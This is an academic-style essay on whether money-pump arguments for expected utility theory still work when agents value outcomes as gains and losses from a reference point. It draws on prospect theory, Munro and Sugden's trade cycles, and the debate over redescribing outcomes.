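# Money-pump arguments for expected utility when outcomes are measured from a reference point

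## Expected utility, money pumps and reference points

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. On this account, an agent should assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the largest sum of these products. Economists have often used the theory to describe how people do choose, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as a theory of how they should. Coherence arguments defend the normative theory by claiming that an agent that doesn't choose as if maximising expected utility is exposed to sure losses. The best known is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start minus a payment. Some writers now apply such arguments to AI systems as well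 as to people.

Most of this work takes outcomes to be final states of affairs, meaning what the agent has once the trading stops. But people often seem to value outcomes as gains or losses from where they started. A rise in salary from $50,000 to $55,000 and a cut from $60,000 to $55,000 result in the same salary, yet hardly anyone would feel the same about them. It is much less clear what a money pump proves about an agent that values outcomes in this way.

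### The formula and the four axioms

The objects of choice are prospects. A prospect L is a list of possible outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to one. The economists O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, write its expected utility as

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u is the function that assigns each outcome its utility. Nobody can look inside an agent and read off u, though. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got round the problem in 1944 by starting from preferences. If an agent's preferences over prospects meet certain conditions, they showed, then some u exists for which the agent ranks prospects exactly as the formula does. The modern version has four conditions, or axioms:

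- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and a biscuit to a coin toss between coffee and a biscuit.
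- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between A and C is worse. No outcome is so good or so terrible that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

Completeness, transitivity and continuity give a well-behaved ranking. Independence makes that ranking linear in the probabilities, and it has caused most of the later difficulties with the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence as an axiom because they assumed it without noticing, as O'Donoghue and Sprenger recount. The economist Paul Samuelson suspected this, and Edmond Malinvaud confirmed it in a 1952 note.

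The preferences fix u only up to a positive affine transformation, so replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, changes no choices. Suppose $0, $50 and $100 have utilities 0, 7 and 10. The agent then prefers a sure $50 (utility 7) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (expected utility 5). Multiplying each utility by 3 and adding 20 gives 20, 41 and 50, and the sure $50 is still better, by 41 to 35. Squaring the original utilities also keeps the three amounts in order, but it gives 0, 49 and 100, which makes the gamble better, by 50 to 49. The preferences therefore determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but the unit and the zero are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

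The axioms don't specify what an outcome is. In practice, economists nearly always make the large additional assumption that outcomes are levels of final wealth, so a prospect that pays x to someone who already owns w has utility u(w + x).

### The pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens his defence of expected utility with a story set in 1955. A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money. She prefers A to B for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle.

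The dean charges her $20 a swap. She pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and nothing in her preferences prevents the dean from repeating the swaps. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published this example in 1955, according to Gustafsson, and the name "money pump" followed ten years later.

The argument assumes that if she strictly prefers C to A, she also prefers C minus some fee, perhaps a tiny one, to A. She would therefore pay that fee to trade A for C.

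A more serious worry is that she could foresee the loss. The argument is only compelling if she knows the whole series of offers beforehand, since losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational. But if she knows the offers, she can reason backwards from the last one. In a version where only the last swap has a fee, she knows that if she ever holds B, she will pay to get A back and end up with A⁻, which is contract A minus the fee. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A⁻, and she prefers C to A⁻. So she accepts C, refuses to trade it for B, and pays nothing.

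Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the order of the offers. Now the dean first offers A⁻ for A, so that she would pay at once and get no further offers. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses again, he offers C for A. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. Refusing the middle offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so she takes A⁻. Because she foresees her later choices, she pays to keep a contract that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

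The argument also relies on two assumptions that are important for gains and losses. One is that the candidate's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. The other concerns how finely she may describe outcomes. She might say that she ends up with A⁻ when she could have kept A, which is worse than plain A⁻, and that she likes this less than B. Gustafsson answers that without limits on such redescription, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. The pump alone then cannot settle whether one may rationally care about an outcome being a gain or a loss.

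### What the theorem proves and what the pump adds

The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* sets out the usual case for expected utility in three steps: lay down axioms, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that anyone who obeys them ranks options by expected utility. The proof is a mathematical result called a representation theorem, and it applies only to agents who obey the axioms. It therefore doesn't show that an agent who breaks one, for example by having cyclic preferences, is foolish or will lose money.

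Money pumps are used to argue that the axioms of expected utility theory are requirements of rationality. Gustafsson offers what he considers compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. His argument for transitivity presupposes completeness, and his argument for independence presupposes both.

The argument needs two further premises to get from the lost fee to the conclusion that the agent's preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation, including those without an exploiter. Given the second premise, it does not matter how often anyone meets an exploiter like the dean,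 and the argument in this form does not imply that agents with odd preferences will do badly in the world.

A critic can therefore accept the theorem and still deny that a given agent would make the trades in the money pump, or that paying would be a mistake if it did.

### Gains, losses and the value function

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz suggested that people might assign utility to gains and losses from their present wealth. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) developed that idea in *Prospect Theory*, which became the best-known rival to expected utility as a description of how people choose. Central to the theory is a value function v. An agent values an outcome x at v(x − r), where r is its reference point, the level from which it counts gains and losses. The reference point itself has value zero.

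Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100, whether the amounts are gains or losses.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this with 25 graduate students, who made long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts. They fitted a curve of the form v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses. The median exponent was 0.88 on both sides, and the median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25. With these figures a gain of $100 is worth about 57.5 and a loss of $100 about −129.5. An even chance of winning or losing $100 then has a value of half of 57.5 minus half of 129.5, or about −36. The agent turns it down, and on the fitted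 curve the possible gain would have to rise to about $251 before the bet became acceptable. (The curve overshoots here. In the direct test the median student wanted $202.)

Diminishing sensitivity shows up when all outcomes lie on one side of the reference point. A gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a gain of $200 is worth about 106, less than twice as much, so the agent prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $200. When the same amounts are losses, the agent prefers the gamble, because a sure loss of $100 is worth −129.5 and an even chance of losing $200 is worth about −119.

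The most common assumption is that r is the status quo, meaning what the agent has now. The course notes *Reference dependence* list other candidates, including past consumption, goals and recent expectations. They also give a case where the status quo looks wrong, since the owner of a bicycle shop presumably does not feel a loss each time she sells a bicycle. The theory does not specify which reference point applies when. O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out that this gives it a powerful degree of freedom, because a suitable r can accommodate a great many behaviours.

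### Fixed reference points, decision weights and moving reference points

"Prospect theory violates expected utility" is true, but it lumps together features with very different consequences for the money pump.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than small probabilities and lower than moderate and large ones. This violates the independence axiom wherever the reference point lies. The economist Maurice Allais gave the classic demonstration. Many people prefer 100 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, subtracting 0.89·u(100 million) from both sides of the first preference gives 0.11·u(100 million) > 0.10·u(500 million). The second preference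 implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both.

Professionals also violate independence. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In one problem, 68% chose a sure $25,000 over a bet that paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 in all other cases. The second problem changed only the payoff in those other cases, which became zero under both options, and 77% chose the bet with a chance of $75,000. Independence forbids switching from the first option to the second, but 53% of the managers did so. Every payoff was a gain or zero, so there were no losses to which loss aversion could apply. Decision weights raise their own questions about exploitation, and a theory can have them without a reference point. Prospect theory has both, and Tversky and Kahneman's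 1992 version allows different weights for gains and losses. The questions about weights also apply to the theories of the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which combine such weights with a special role for the status quo.

Without probability weights, someone who measures outcomes from a fixed reference point can still maximize expected utility. Suppose she always counts from $10,000 and, as in prospect theory, feels each dollar below that level more strongly than each dollar above it, in her case twice as strongly. Her utility for final wealth W is W − 10,000 above $10,000 and 2(W − 10,000) below it. This function has a kink, but expected utility theory puts no restriction on the shape of u. As O'Donoghue and Sprenger note, the formula with v(x − r) has the same structure as the original one. She satisfies all four axioms, so a money pump has no violation to exploit.

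She is also loss averse only around the kink. At $50,000 she will take an even bet to lose $100 or win $110, because neither result is near it. By contrast, the loss-averse agent of the behavioural literature, with λ = 2 and no diminishing sensitivity, is indifferent at every level of wealth to an even bet to lose $10 or win $20, and to one to lose $1,000 or win $2,000. No sensible utility function of final wealth can produce this pattern. The economist Matthew Rabin proved results of this kind, and O'Donoghue and Sprenger give an example. If an expected-utility maximiser with diminishing marginal utility were indifferent at every wealth level to an even bet to lose $1 or win $2, they would refuse any even bet with a possible loss of $4, however large the prize. The loss-averse agent avoids this result because the kink is at the reference point r, which moves with the agent's wealth.

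The money-pump argument runs into difficulty when the reference point moves, as two problems that Kahneman and Tversky posed in 1979 show. In the first, a person receives 1,000 and then chooses between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the second, the person receives 2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In final states, both problems offer the same choice between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure amount in the first problem and the gamble in the second. The fitted value function predicts both choices if the person includes the initial payment in the reference point. It assigns about 237 to the sure gain and 218 to the gamble in the first problem, and about −534 to the sure loss and −491 to the gamble in the second. If final states fully describe the options, these choices violate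 description invariance, the requirement that two descriptions of the same option rank alike.

Neither choice on its own violates any of the four axioms. If r is fixed, v is an ordinary utility function. The conflict appears only across choices, and a money pump is a series of choices. If the reference point is the status quo, every trade changes both what the agent owns and the point from which it evaluates the next offer. Gustafsson's candidate has the same preferences over contracts at the third offer as at the first. An agent whose reference point moves may not, if we describe the contracts by their final states. It is not obvious whether this makes the agent easy to exploit or means that the argument doesn't apply to it.

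## The case that a moving reference point makes an agent exploitable

An agent whose reference point moves can prefer one option to another today and reverse that preference tomorrow, even though the options haven't changed. Critics of such preferences argue that someone could charge the agent to swap options after each reversal and so turn it into a money pump.

### Why the same option should keep its ranking

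These reversals violate description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman held in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that a rational preference should not reverse when only the frame changes. They argued this more fully in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), where they ranked four assumptions behind expected utility by their appeal as rules of rational choice.

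Tversky and Kahneman thought cancellation was the easiest rule to give up. Cancellation is related to the independence axiom and requires an agent to ignore any state of the world in which both options have the same result. Many theorists have dropped it because of examples like Allais's. Tversky and Kahneman thought one could question transitivity too, although they mention the money pump as a common argument for it. They ranked invariance and dominance highest, calling both "normatively essential". Dominance requires an agent to choose an option that is better than the other in some state of the world and at least as good in all the others. Because people often break these two rules, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should.

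Their definition of invariance requires an agent to make the same choice under two descriptions if it would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of the same problem. This applies even if the agent hasn't reflected. The rule is hard to reject because the agent would itself agree that nothing relevant had changed.

Tversky and Kahneman offer no money pump for invariance. They consider it so basic that theorists usually assume it without listing it as an axiom. For example, a theorist who writes an option as a list of final amounts and probabilities already assumes that the wording doesn't matter. Someone who doubts invariance may still want to know what they would lose by violating it.

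Kahneman and Tversky, who invented prospect theory, never defended it as a guide to rational choice. They wrote in 1979 that attaching value to changes, and replacing probabilities with decision weights, "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", such as inconsistencies, intransitive choices and violations of dominance.

### What people chose

Kahneman and Tversky's main evidence about changes in wealth came from the two problems with a bonus of 1,000 or 2,000 Israeli pounds, which they gave to different groups. In the gain problem, with the bonus of 1,000, 84% of 70 respondents took the sure amount. In the loss problem, with the bonus of 2,000, 69% of 68 respondents took the gamble. The stakes were hypothetical but large, since the median family's net income at the time was about 3,000 pounds a month.

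Different people answered the two problems, so no single person reversed a preference. But if the groups were alike, at least 53% of people (84 + 69 − 100) would have taken the sure amount in the gain problem and the gamble in the loss problem.

Tversky and Kahneman later repeated the test in dollars. They told 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200, and 72% took the sure gain. They told another 128 people to imagine being $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200, and 64% gambled. Counting the initial money, both groups faced a choice between $400 for sure and an even chance of $300 or $500. Other questions showed that a $200 difference in initial wealth had little or no effect on choices by itself, so the change of reference point was the likelier cause.

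None of these people lost anything by choosing as they did. In another problem, most people did give up money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. The 73% who did both ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would together have given them the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3% chose that pair. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. A smaller version with real money gave the same pattern.

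In this problem, the reference point stays at the status quo for both decisions, but people evaluate each decision separately with a curved value function. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 predicts both choices even without decision weights. It gives the sure gain a value of about 124 against 109 for the gamble, and the sure loss about −762 against −737. So valuing gains and losses can cost an agent money without any exploiter, though here only once.

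It is less clear whether people would stand by such choices. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky thought that people normally correct these anomalies when they notice them, but often have no chance to notice. Their later experience was more mixed. They gave people a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, in which one programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. Most respondents preferred the certain result when the description counted lives saved, and the gamble when it counted lives lost. Even after seeing both versions and discussing the conflict, many people still wanted to play safe in one and gamble in the other, although they accepted invariance as a rule and wished to be consistent. Someone trying to exploit them would hope for roughly this combination.

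### A pump by redescription

The paired problems can be turned into a money pump. The figures here are a new illustration and don't come from Kahneman and Tversky. Take an agent that values a gain of d at √d and a loss of d at −√d. It has no loss aversion and no decision weights, and it subtracts any fee from the outcomes before valuing them. It can hold either of two things:

- S, which is 1,500 for sure
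- G, which is an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000

The agent begins with G. The exploiter gets it to measure outcomes from 1,000, as in the gain problem. G is now an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing, with a value of ½√1,000, or about 15.8. S is a sure gain of 500, with a value of √500, or about 22.4. If the agent pays a fee f for S, the value of S falls to √(500 − f), which is about 15.8 when f is 250. So the agent will pay up to 250 to swap G for S.

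Now the exploiter gets the agent to count from 2,000, as in the loss problem. S has become a sure loss of 500, worth −22.4, while G is an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, worth −15.8. If the agent pays f to get G back, the value of G falls to

−½√f − ½√(1,000 + f).

At f = 125 this is −½(11.2 + 33.5), or about −22.4, the same as keeping S. The agent will therefore pay up to 125 to swap back. It then holds G again and has lost up to 375. If the exploiter omits the fees already paid from the next description, the round can start again on the same terms.

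A square root bends much more than the curve fitted to real choices. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the maximum fees fall to about 45 and 37. The fees also depend on whether the agent evaluates a gamble and its price together or separately. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people usually evaluate them separately, in which case the square-root agent would pay up to about 43 for each swap.

Loss aversion does not make the agent more careful here if fees are subtracted from outcomes. Neither option contains a loss when outcomes are measured from 1,000, and every outcome is a loss when they are measured from 2,000, so multiplying all losses by 2.25 does not change the comparison. If the agent evaluates fees separately, loss aversion of 2.25 lowers the first maximum fee from 43 to about 8 but leaves the second at 43.

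Loss aversion alone is enough to create a redescription pump. Suppose an agent has no diminishing sensitivity but counts each unit of loss twice. It can choose between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,100. Counting from 1,000, it values the sure amount at 500 and the gamble at 550, and it will pay up to about 33 to move to the gamble. Counting from 1,500, it values the sure amount at 0 and the gamble at ½ × 600 − ½ × 2 × 500 = −200, and it will pay up to 100 to move back. An agent that values every unit of gain and loss equally ranks the two options the same way from either reference point, so it can't be pumped like this. Tversky and Kahneman likewise note that people who ranked gambles by their average payoff would always satisfy invariance.

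Both pumps rely on the exploiter being able to choose the reference point. Suppose instead that the reference point is whatever the agent currently holds, and let a coin decide G, with 2,000 for heads and 1,000 for tails. If the agent holds G and considers S, it stands to lose 500 on heads and gain 500 on tails. If it holds S and considers G, it stands to gain 500 on heads and lose 500 on tails. Either swap is an even bet of 500, with a value of

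½√500 − ½λ√500,

where λ again measures loss aversion. This is negative whenever λ is above 1, so a loss-averse agent refuses both swaps even when they are free. With λ equal to 1 it is indifferent, and any fee puts it off.

This calculation assumes that the agent compares its holdings one side of the coin at a time. It could instead use the average of G, which is 1,500, as its reference point while holding G. If it is loss averse, it would then pay something to swap G for S, but once it had S it wouldn't pay to swap back, so there is no cycle in that case either.

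Kahneman and Tversky say that someone making an offer can shift another person's reference point through the offer's wording. For example, the credit card lobby reportedly insists that shops call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount, because, as Tversky and Kahneman explain, customers find it easier to forgo a discount than to accept a surcharge. A reference point can also lag behind a recent change in wealth. They imagine someone who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. If he hasn't got used to the loss, he is likely to see the choice as one between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and to gamble.

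These examples make a single shift in the reference point believable. The pump requires much more, because the exploiter has to move the agent's reference point from 1,000 to 2,000 and back, for the same two options, each time it wants to collect. An agent that translated every offer into final states before choosing could not be exploited this way.

### A pump by trade

An exploiter who can't choose the reference point directly may still be able to move it by trading. If the reference point is the status quo, every accepted trade resets it.

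In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman extended their ideas from gambles to riskless choices between bundles of ordinary goods. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, set out that theory and showed that it permits cycles. For any fixed reference point, the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all bundles. The theory also assumes loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity to both gains and losses, which govern how the ranking changes when the reference point moves. Tversky and Kahneman took the reference point as given. Cycles become a practical problem when the reference point follows the agent's holdings, and Munro and Sugden think it does so quickly.

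The simplest version of the theory adds up the value of the change in each good:

u(x, r) = v₁(x₁ − r₁) + v₂(x₂ − r₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ − rₙ),

where x is the bundle on offer, r is the bundle the agent has now, and keeping r has value zero. The agent accepts a trade if u is positive. Kahneman told Munro and Sugden that he and Tversky had started from this version.

For a worked example, which again is new and not Munro and Sugden's, let v be the square root of a gain and −1.2 times the square root of a loss, for every good. The agent is therefore mildly loss averse. It starts with ten units each of three goods and gets these offers:

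| Trade | Change in the three goods | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) to (11, 8, 11) | +1, −2, +1 | 1 − 1.2√2 + 1 ≈ 0.30 |
| (11, 8, 11) to (12, 9, 9) | +1, +1, −2 | 1 + 1 − 1.2√2 ≈ 0.30 |
| (12, 9, 9) to (10, 10, 10) | −2, +1, +1 | −1.2√2 + 1 + 1 ≈ 0.30 |

The agent prefers to make each of the three trades, and together they return it to where it began. The exploiter can therefore add a fee of 0.04 units of a fourth good to each trade. The fee reduces the value of a trade by 1.2√0.04 = 0.24, which still leaves about 0.06. After one round, the agent has its original three goods and 0.12 units less of the fourth. It would not have given up 0.12 units for nothing in a single step, since that has a value of about −0.42. But it will keep repeating the round, and a stock of 12 units lasts for 100 rounds.

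The cycle works because the agent gives up units in pairs and gets them back one at a time. Losing two units at once is only 1.41 times as bad as losing one, while each unit that comes back counts in full. Loss aversion would make the agent refuse all three trades if losses counted more than 1.41 times as much as gains, but here they count only 1.2 times as much.

Munro and Sugden need only two goods for their own example, with bundles (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). For the first good, a gain of one unit is worth 12 and a gain of two units is worth 13, while the corresponding losses are worth −13 and −14. For the second good, the gains are worth 9 and 17 and the losses −10 and −18. Moving from (1, 3) to (2, 2) is worth 12 − 10 = 2, and so is moving on to (3, 1). Going straight back to (1, 3) is worth 17 − 14 = 3. The first good matters more in small trades and the second in large ones, so the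 agent moves towards the first good in small steps and returns in one large step.

No one misdescribes an offer in either example, but both require the agent to judge each trade without considering what it will want afterwards. An agent with foresight might refuse the first trade.

### Loss aversion alone gives no trading cycle

These cycles require diminishing sensitivity to losses. For the simple additive version of the theory, one can prove that no cycle exists if each v is concave throughout, meaning that each further unit of gain adds no more than the one before and each further unit of loss hurts at least as much as the one before. Loss aversion without diminishing sensitivity has this shape, with two straight lines and the steeper one on the side of losses.

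Imagine a cycle of K trades that the agent strictly prefers to make. Take one good i and write dᵢ₁, …, dᵢₖ for the changes in it over the K trades. The agent ends with what it had, so these changes add up to zero and their average is zero. Jensen's inequality is a standard result about concave functions: the average of the values is never above the value of the average. Here this gives

[v(dᵢ₁) + … + v(dᵢₖ)] / K ≤ v(0) = 0.

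The values of the changes in good i therefore add up to zero or less. The same holds for every other good, so the total value of all K trades is zero or less. But the agent only makes trades with a positive value, so no such cycle exists. Fees make exploitation even harder, because the average change in the good used for payment is then below zero. Munro and Sugden state a result of this kind in a note, for strictly concave value functions.

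In this model, an agent that is only loss averse can't be money-pumped through trade, but someone who controls its reference point can pump it by redescribing outcomes. If the agent also has diminishing sensitivity to losses, it can be pumped through trade when that effect is strong enough to outweigh loss aversion.

With realistic numbers it hardly ever is. Extend the three-good cycle to n goods, so that in each trade the agent loses n − 1 units of one good and gains one unit of each of the others. With the 1992 median estimates, an exponent of 0.88 and loss aversion of 2.25, each trade has a value of

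(n − 1) − 2.25(n − 1)^0.88.

This is positive only if (n − 1)^0.12 is greater than 2.25, so n − 1 must be at least 861. The exploiter would need 862 different goods, and the agent would have to hand over 861 units of a single good in each trade.

Choosing the bundles more cleverly doesn't help as long as the same curve applies to every good. Total gains equal total losses over a full cycle, so in at least one trade the agent gains no more units than it loses. That trade can look attractive only if the gains are spread over many goods while the loss is concentrated, and overcoming loss aversion of 2.25 takes at least 861 goods on the gaining side. This protection depends on both the estimated exponent of 0.88 and the estimated loss aversion of 2.25. Seven goods in total would be enough if the exponent alone were lowered to 0.5, and six if loss aversion alone were lowered to 1.2.

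The figure of 862 warrants some caution because the estimates come from 25 students choosing between money gambles, and people need not value chocolate and holidays on the same curve. Munro and Sugden's cycle works with only two goods because the curves for those goods have different shapes and losses count only 6 to 11% more than gains.

The additive model is also a doubtful description of how people trade. Munro and Sugden point out that, because its agent cares only about changes, an agent that once trades some of one good for another at given prices will want to repeat the trade until the first good runs out. More importantly, they find that diminishing sensitivity to losses isn't needed to explain any of the known effects of reference points on choices between goods. Tversky and Kahneman took that assumption from gambles, where there is evidence for it. Munro and Sugden know of no observed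 cycles of this kind, and in their own theory they rule them out by assumption.

A defender of the money pump could reply that this concerns only how often the trade pump would work. On Gustafsson's approach, one possible case of exploitation is enough, and a cycle with 862 goods is possible. But the number of goods matters a great deal to whether such an agent would lose money in practice.

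## The case for counting the change as part of the outcome

Both pumps in the previous section assume that an agent that gives something up and later gets it back has returned to where it began. A defender of expected utility can deny this. Ending up with 1,500 is a disappointment if the agent expected 2,000 and a pleasant surprise if it expected 1,000. If these are two different outcomes, an agent may value them differently without breaking any axiom.

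The axioms of expected utility do not tie outcomes to final wealth. Kahneman and Tversky noted this in 1979, and Werner and Zank (2018) make the same point in *A Revealed Reference Point for Prospect Theory*. An expected-utility theorist may therefore treat outcomes as changes from a reference point, give that point a utility of zero and call everything below it a loss.

### What happens to the pump

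Write each outcome as a pair: (final amount; reference point). The agent in the redescription pump paid to swap a gamble between 1,000 and 2,000 for a sure 1,500, and then paid to swap back. In the new notation, this is what happens:

1. The agent starts with an even chance of (1,000; 1,000) or (2,000; 1,000). It prefers (1,500; 1,000) and pays for it.
2. The exploiter gets the agent to count from 2,000. It now holds (1,500; 2,000), which it never chose.
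3. It prefers an even chance of (1,000; 2,000) or (2,000; 2,000), and pays for that.

The first and final gambles share no outcomes. A single utility function, u(x; r) = v(x − r), ranks everything on the list, so the agent satisfies all four axioms.

The trade pump, in which the agent trades bundle A for B, B for C, and C for A, fails for a similar reason. The agent prefers "B, coming from A" to "A, as before", and then "C, coming from B" to "B, as before". Transitivity would link these two preferences only if "B, coming from A" and "B, as before" were the same outcome. When the agent gets A back, it has "A, coming from C", which it didn't have at the start.

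The agent has still lost money. If the exploiter gets it to count from 1,000 again, it ends up with its original gamble minus two fees, even in the new notation. But the agent's preferences explain only the two swaps. The exploiter caused the shifts of reference point in between, and the first shift lowered the value of the agent's holding from about 22 to about −22. Similarly, a householder who pays a glazier every time someone breaks a window loses money, but isn't irrational for preferring whole windows.

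### The triviality objection

But the same move can excuse any pattern of choice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses an example by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Once he distinguishes these two ways of staying at home, his cycle becomes an ordinary ranking of four outcomes.

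Maurice's distinction may be legitimate, but anyone with cyclic preferences can draw a similar one, whether or not they care about it, and transitivity then rules out no preferences. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. It is as serious for the money pump as for the axioms, since an agent can always claim that what it got back differs from what it gave up.

Decision theorists had seen the danger long before. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with such redescriptions "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without any constraints the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote both and also object that even a plausible redescription saves the axiom only because the axiom no longer applies to the case.

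Baccelli and Mongin take their example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the medium slice from a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice of cake. When the plate has only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. If we describe each option as the slice she takes together with the slices she leaves for others, neither set of options contains the other, so the rule no longer applies to her choices. Baccelli and Mongin also want the redescribed rule to imply her second choice, given her first.

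The pairs in the pump are open to the same complaint, because they save transitivity by removing the shared middle term. The formula v(x − r) does have some content, since it requires the agent to treat 1,500 counted from 1,000 exactly like 2,500 counted from 2,000, and an agent could fail to do this. But that requirement comes from the formula, not the axioms.

Baccelli and Mongin propose testing a redescription by working it out with existing theories. They apply this test to Allais's problem, where a popular defence is that getting nothing is worse when a sure 100 million was available. One version relies on regret, which compares what the agent got with what the other option would have paid in the same state of the world. The standard criteria for avoiding regret satisfy the sure-thing principle, Leonard Savage's counterpart to independence, so they don't produce Allais's choices. Another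 version relies on disappointment, which compares what the agent got with what the same gamble might have paid. Getting nothing from a gamble worth 139 million on average is more disappointing than getting it from one worth 50 million. Disappointment does produce Allais's choices, but it violates the sure-thing principle.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule of expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. He thinks it unfortunate that different projects share the name "expected utility theory". In some, utility covers everything the agent cares about, including regret, while in others it covers only material goods, so the theorist has to change the rule to account for anything else.

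### What counts as a difference

Broome answers the emptiness problem by treating two outcomes as distinct exactly when their differences make it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a variant in which any difference may make outcomes distinct, but rationality requires indifference between them where nothing justifies a preference. Gustafsson's limit on redescription works in much the same way.

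James Dreier and Philip Pettit suggest less demanding rules, which Baccelli and Mongin state in wording taken from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Under Dreier's rule, two outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Under Pettit's, they count as different if and only if they differ in some property the agent wants or dislikes.

Suppose first that a person expected 2,000, received 1,500 and feels the loss. All three rules can treat this as a different outcome from an unexpected 1,500, because her distress is a reason to prefer the latter, she does prefer it, and distress is a property she dislikes. Broome's rule gives a less certain answer than the other two because, as Baccelli and Mongin point out, "rational" can mean two things. It may mean only that her choices are consistent once we grant that she minds disappointment. On a stricter reading, her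 disappointment must also be reasonable, and perhaps she had no good reason to expect 2,000. The lenient reading excludes almost nothing, so Broome needs something like the strict one to solve his own problem.

The rules disagree about cases where only the wording changes. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same result for the same 600 people. Under Broome's strict rule they are one outcome, so anyone whose choice reverses with the wording is inconsistent. Under Dreier's and Pettit's rules, it depends on whether the person prefers one wording to the other. Many of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents accepted invariance as a principle, so they presumably had no such preference, and their reversal is still a mistake. But someone who sincerely preferred the wording about saving people would not be inconsistent.

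Mamou raises this possibility himself. He argues that we can call the respondents inconsistent only if we assume that the two descriptions represent the same problem for them. He concludes that decision theory can only test consistency within a given description, and that a separate theory is needed to establish which descriptions are admissible, but he doesn't supply one.

Dreier's good objection to Broome is that a reason Maurice could have had may not be the reason he acted on. If Maurice never thought about cowardice, his preferences really are cyclic. Dreier would therefore ask him whether he prefers "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home, whatever the alternative to home was, so she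 fails Dreier's test, although her reason seems as good as Maurice's. One could ask her about Rome instead, but then an agent may have to answer a great many such questions to prove its rationality.

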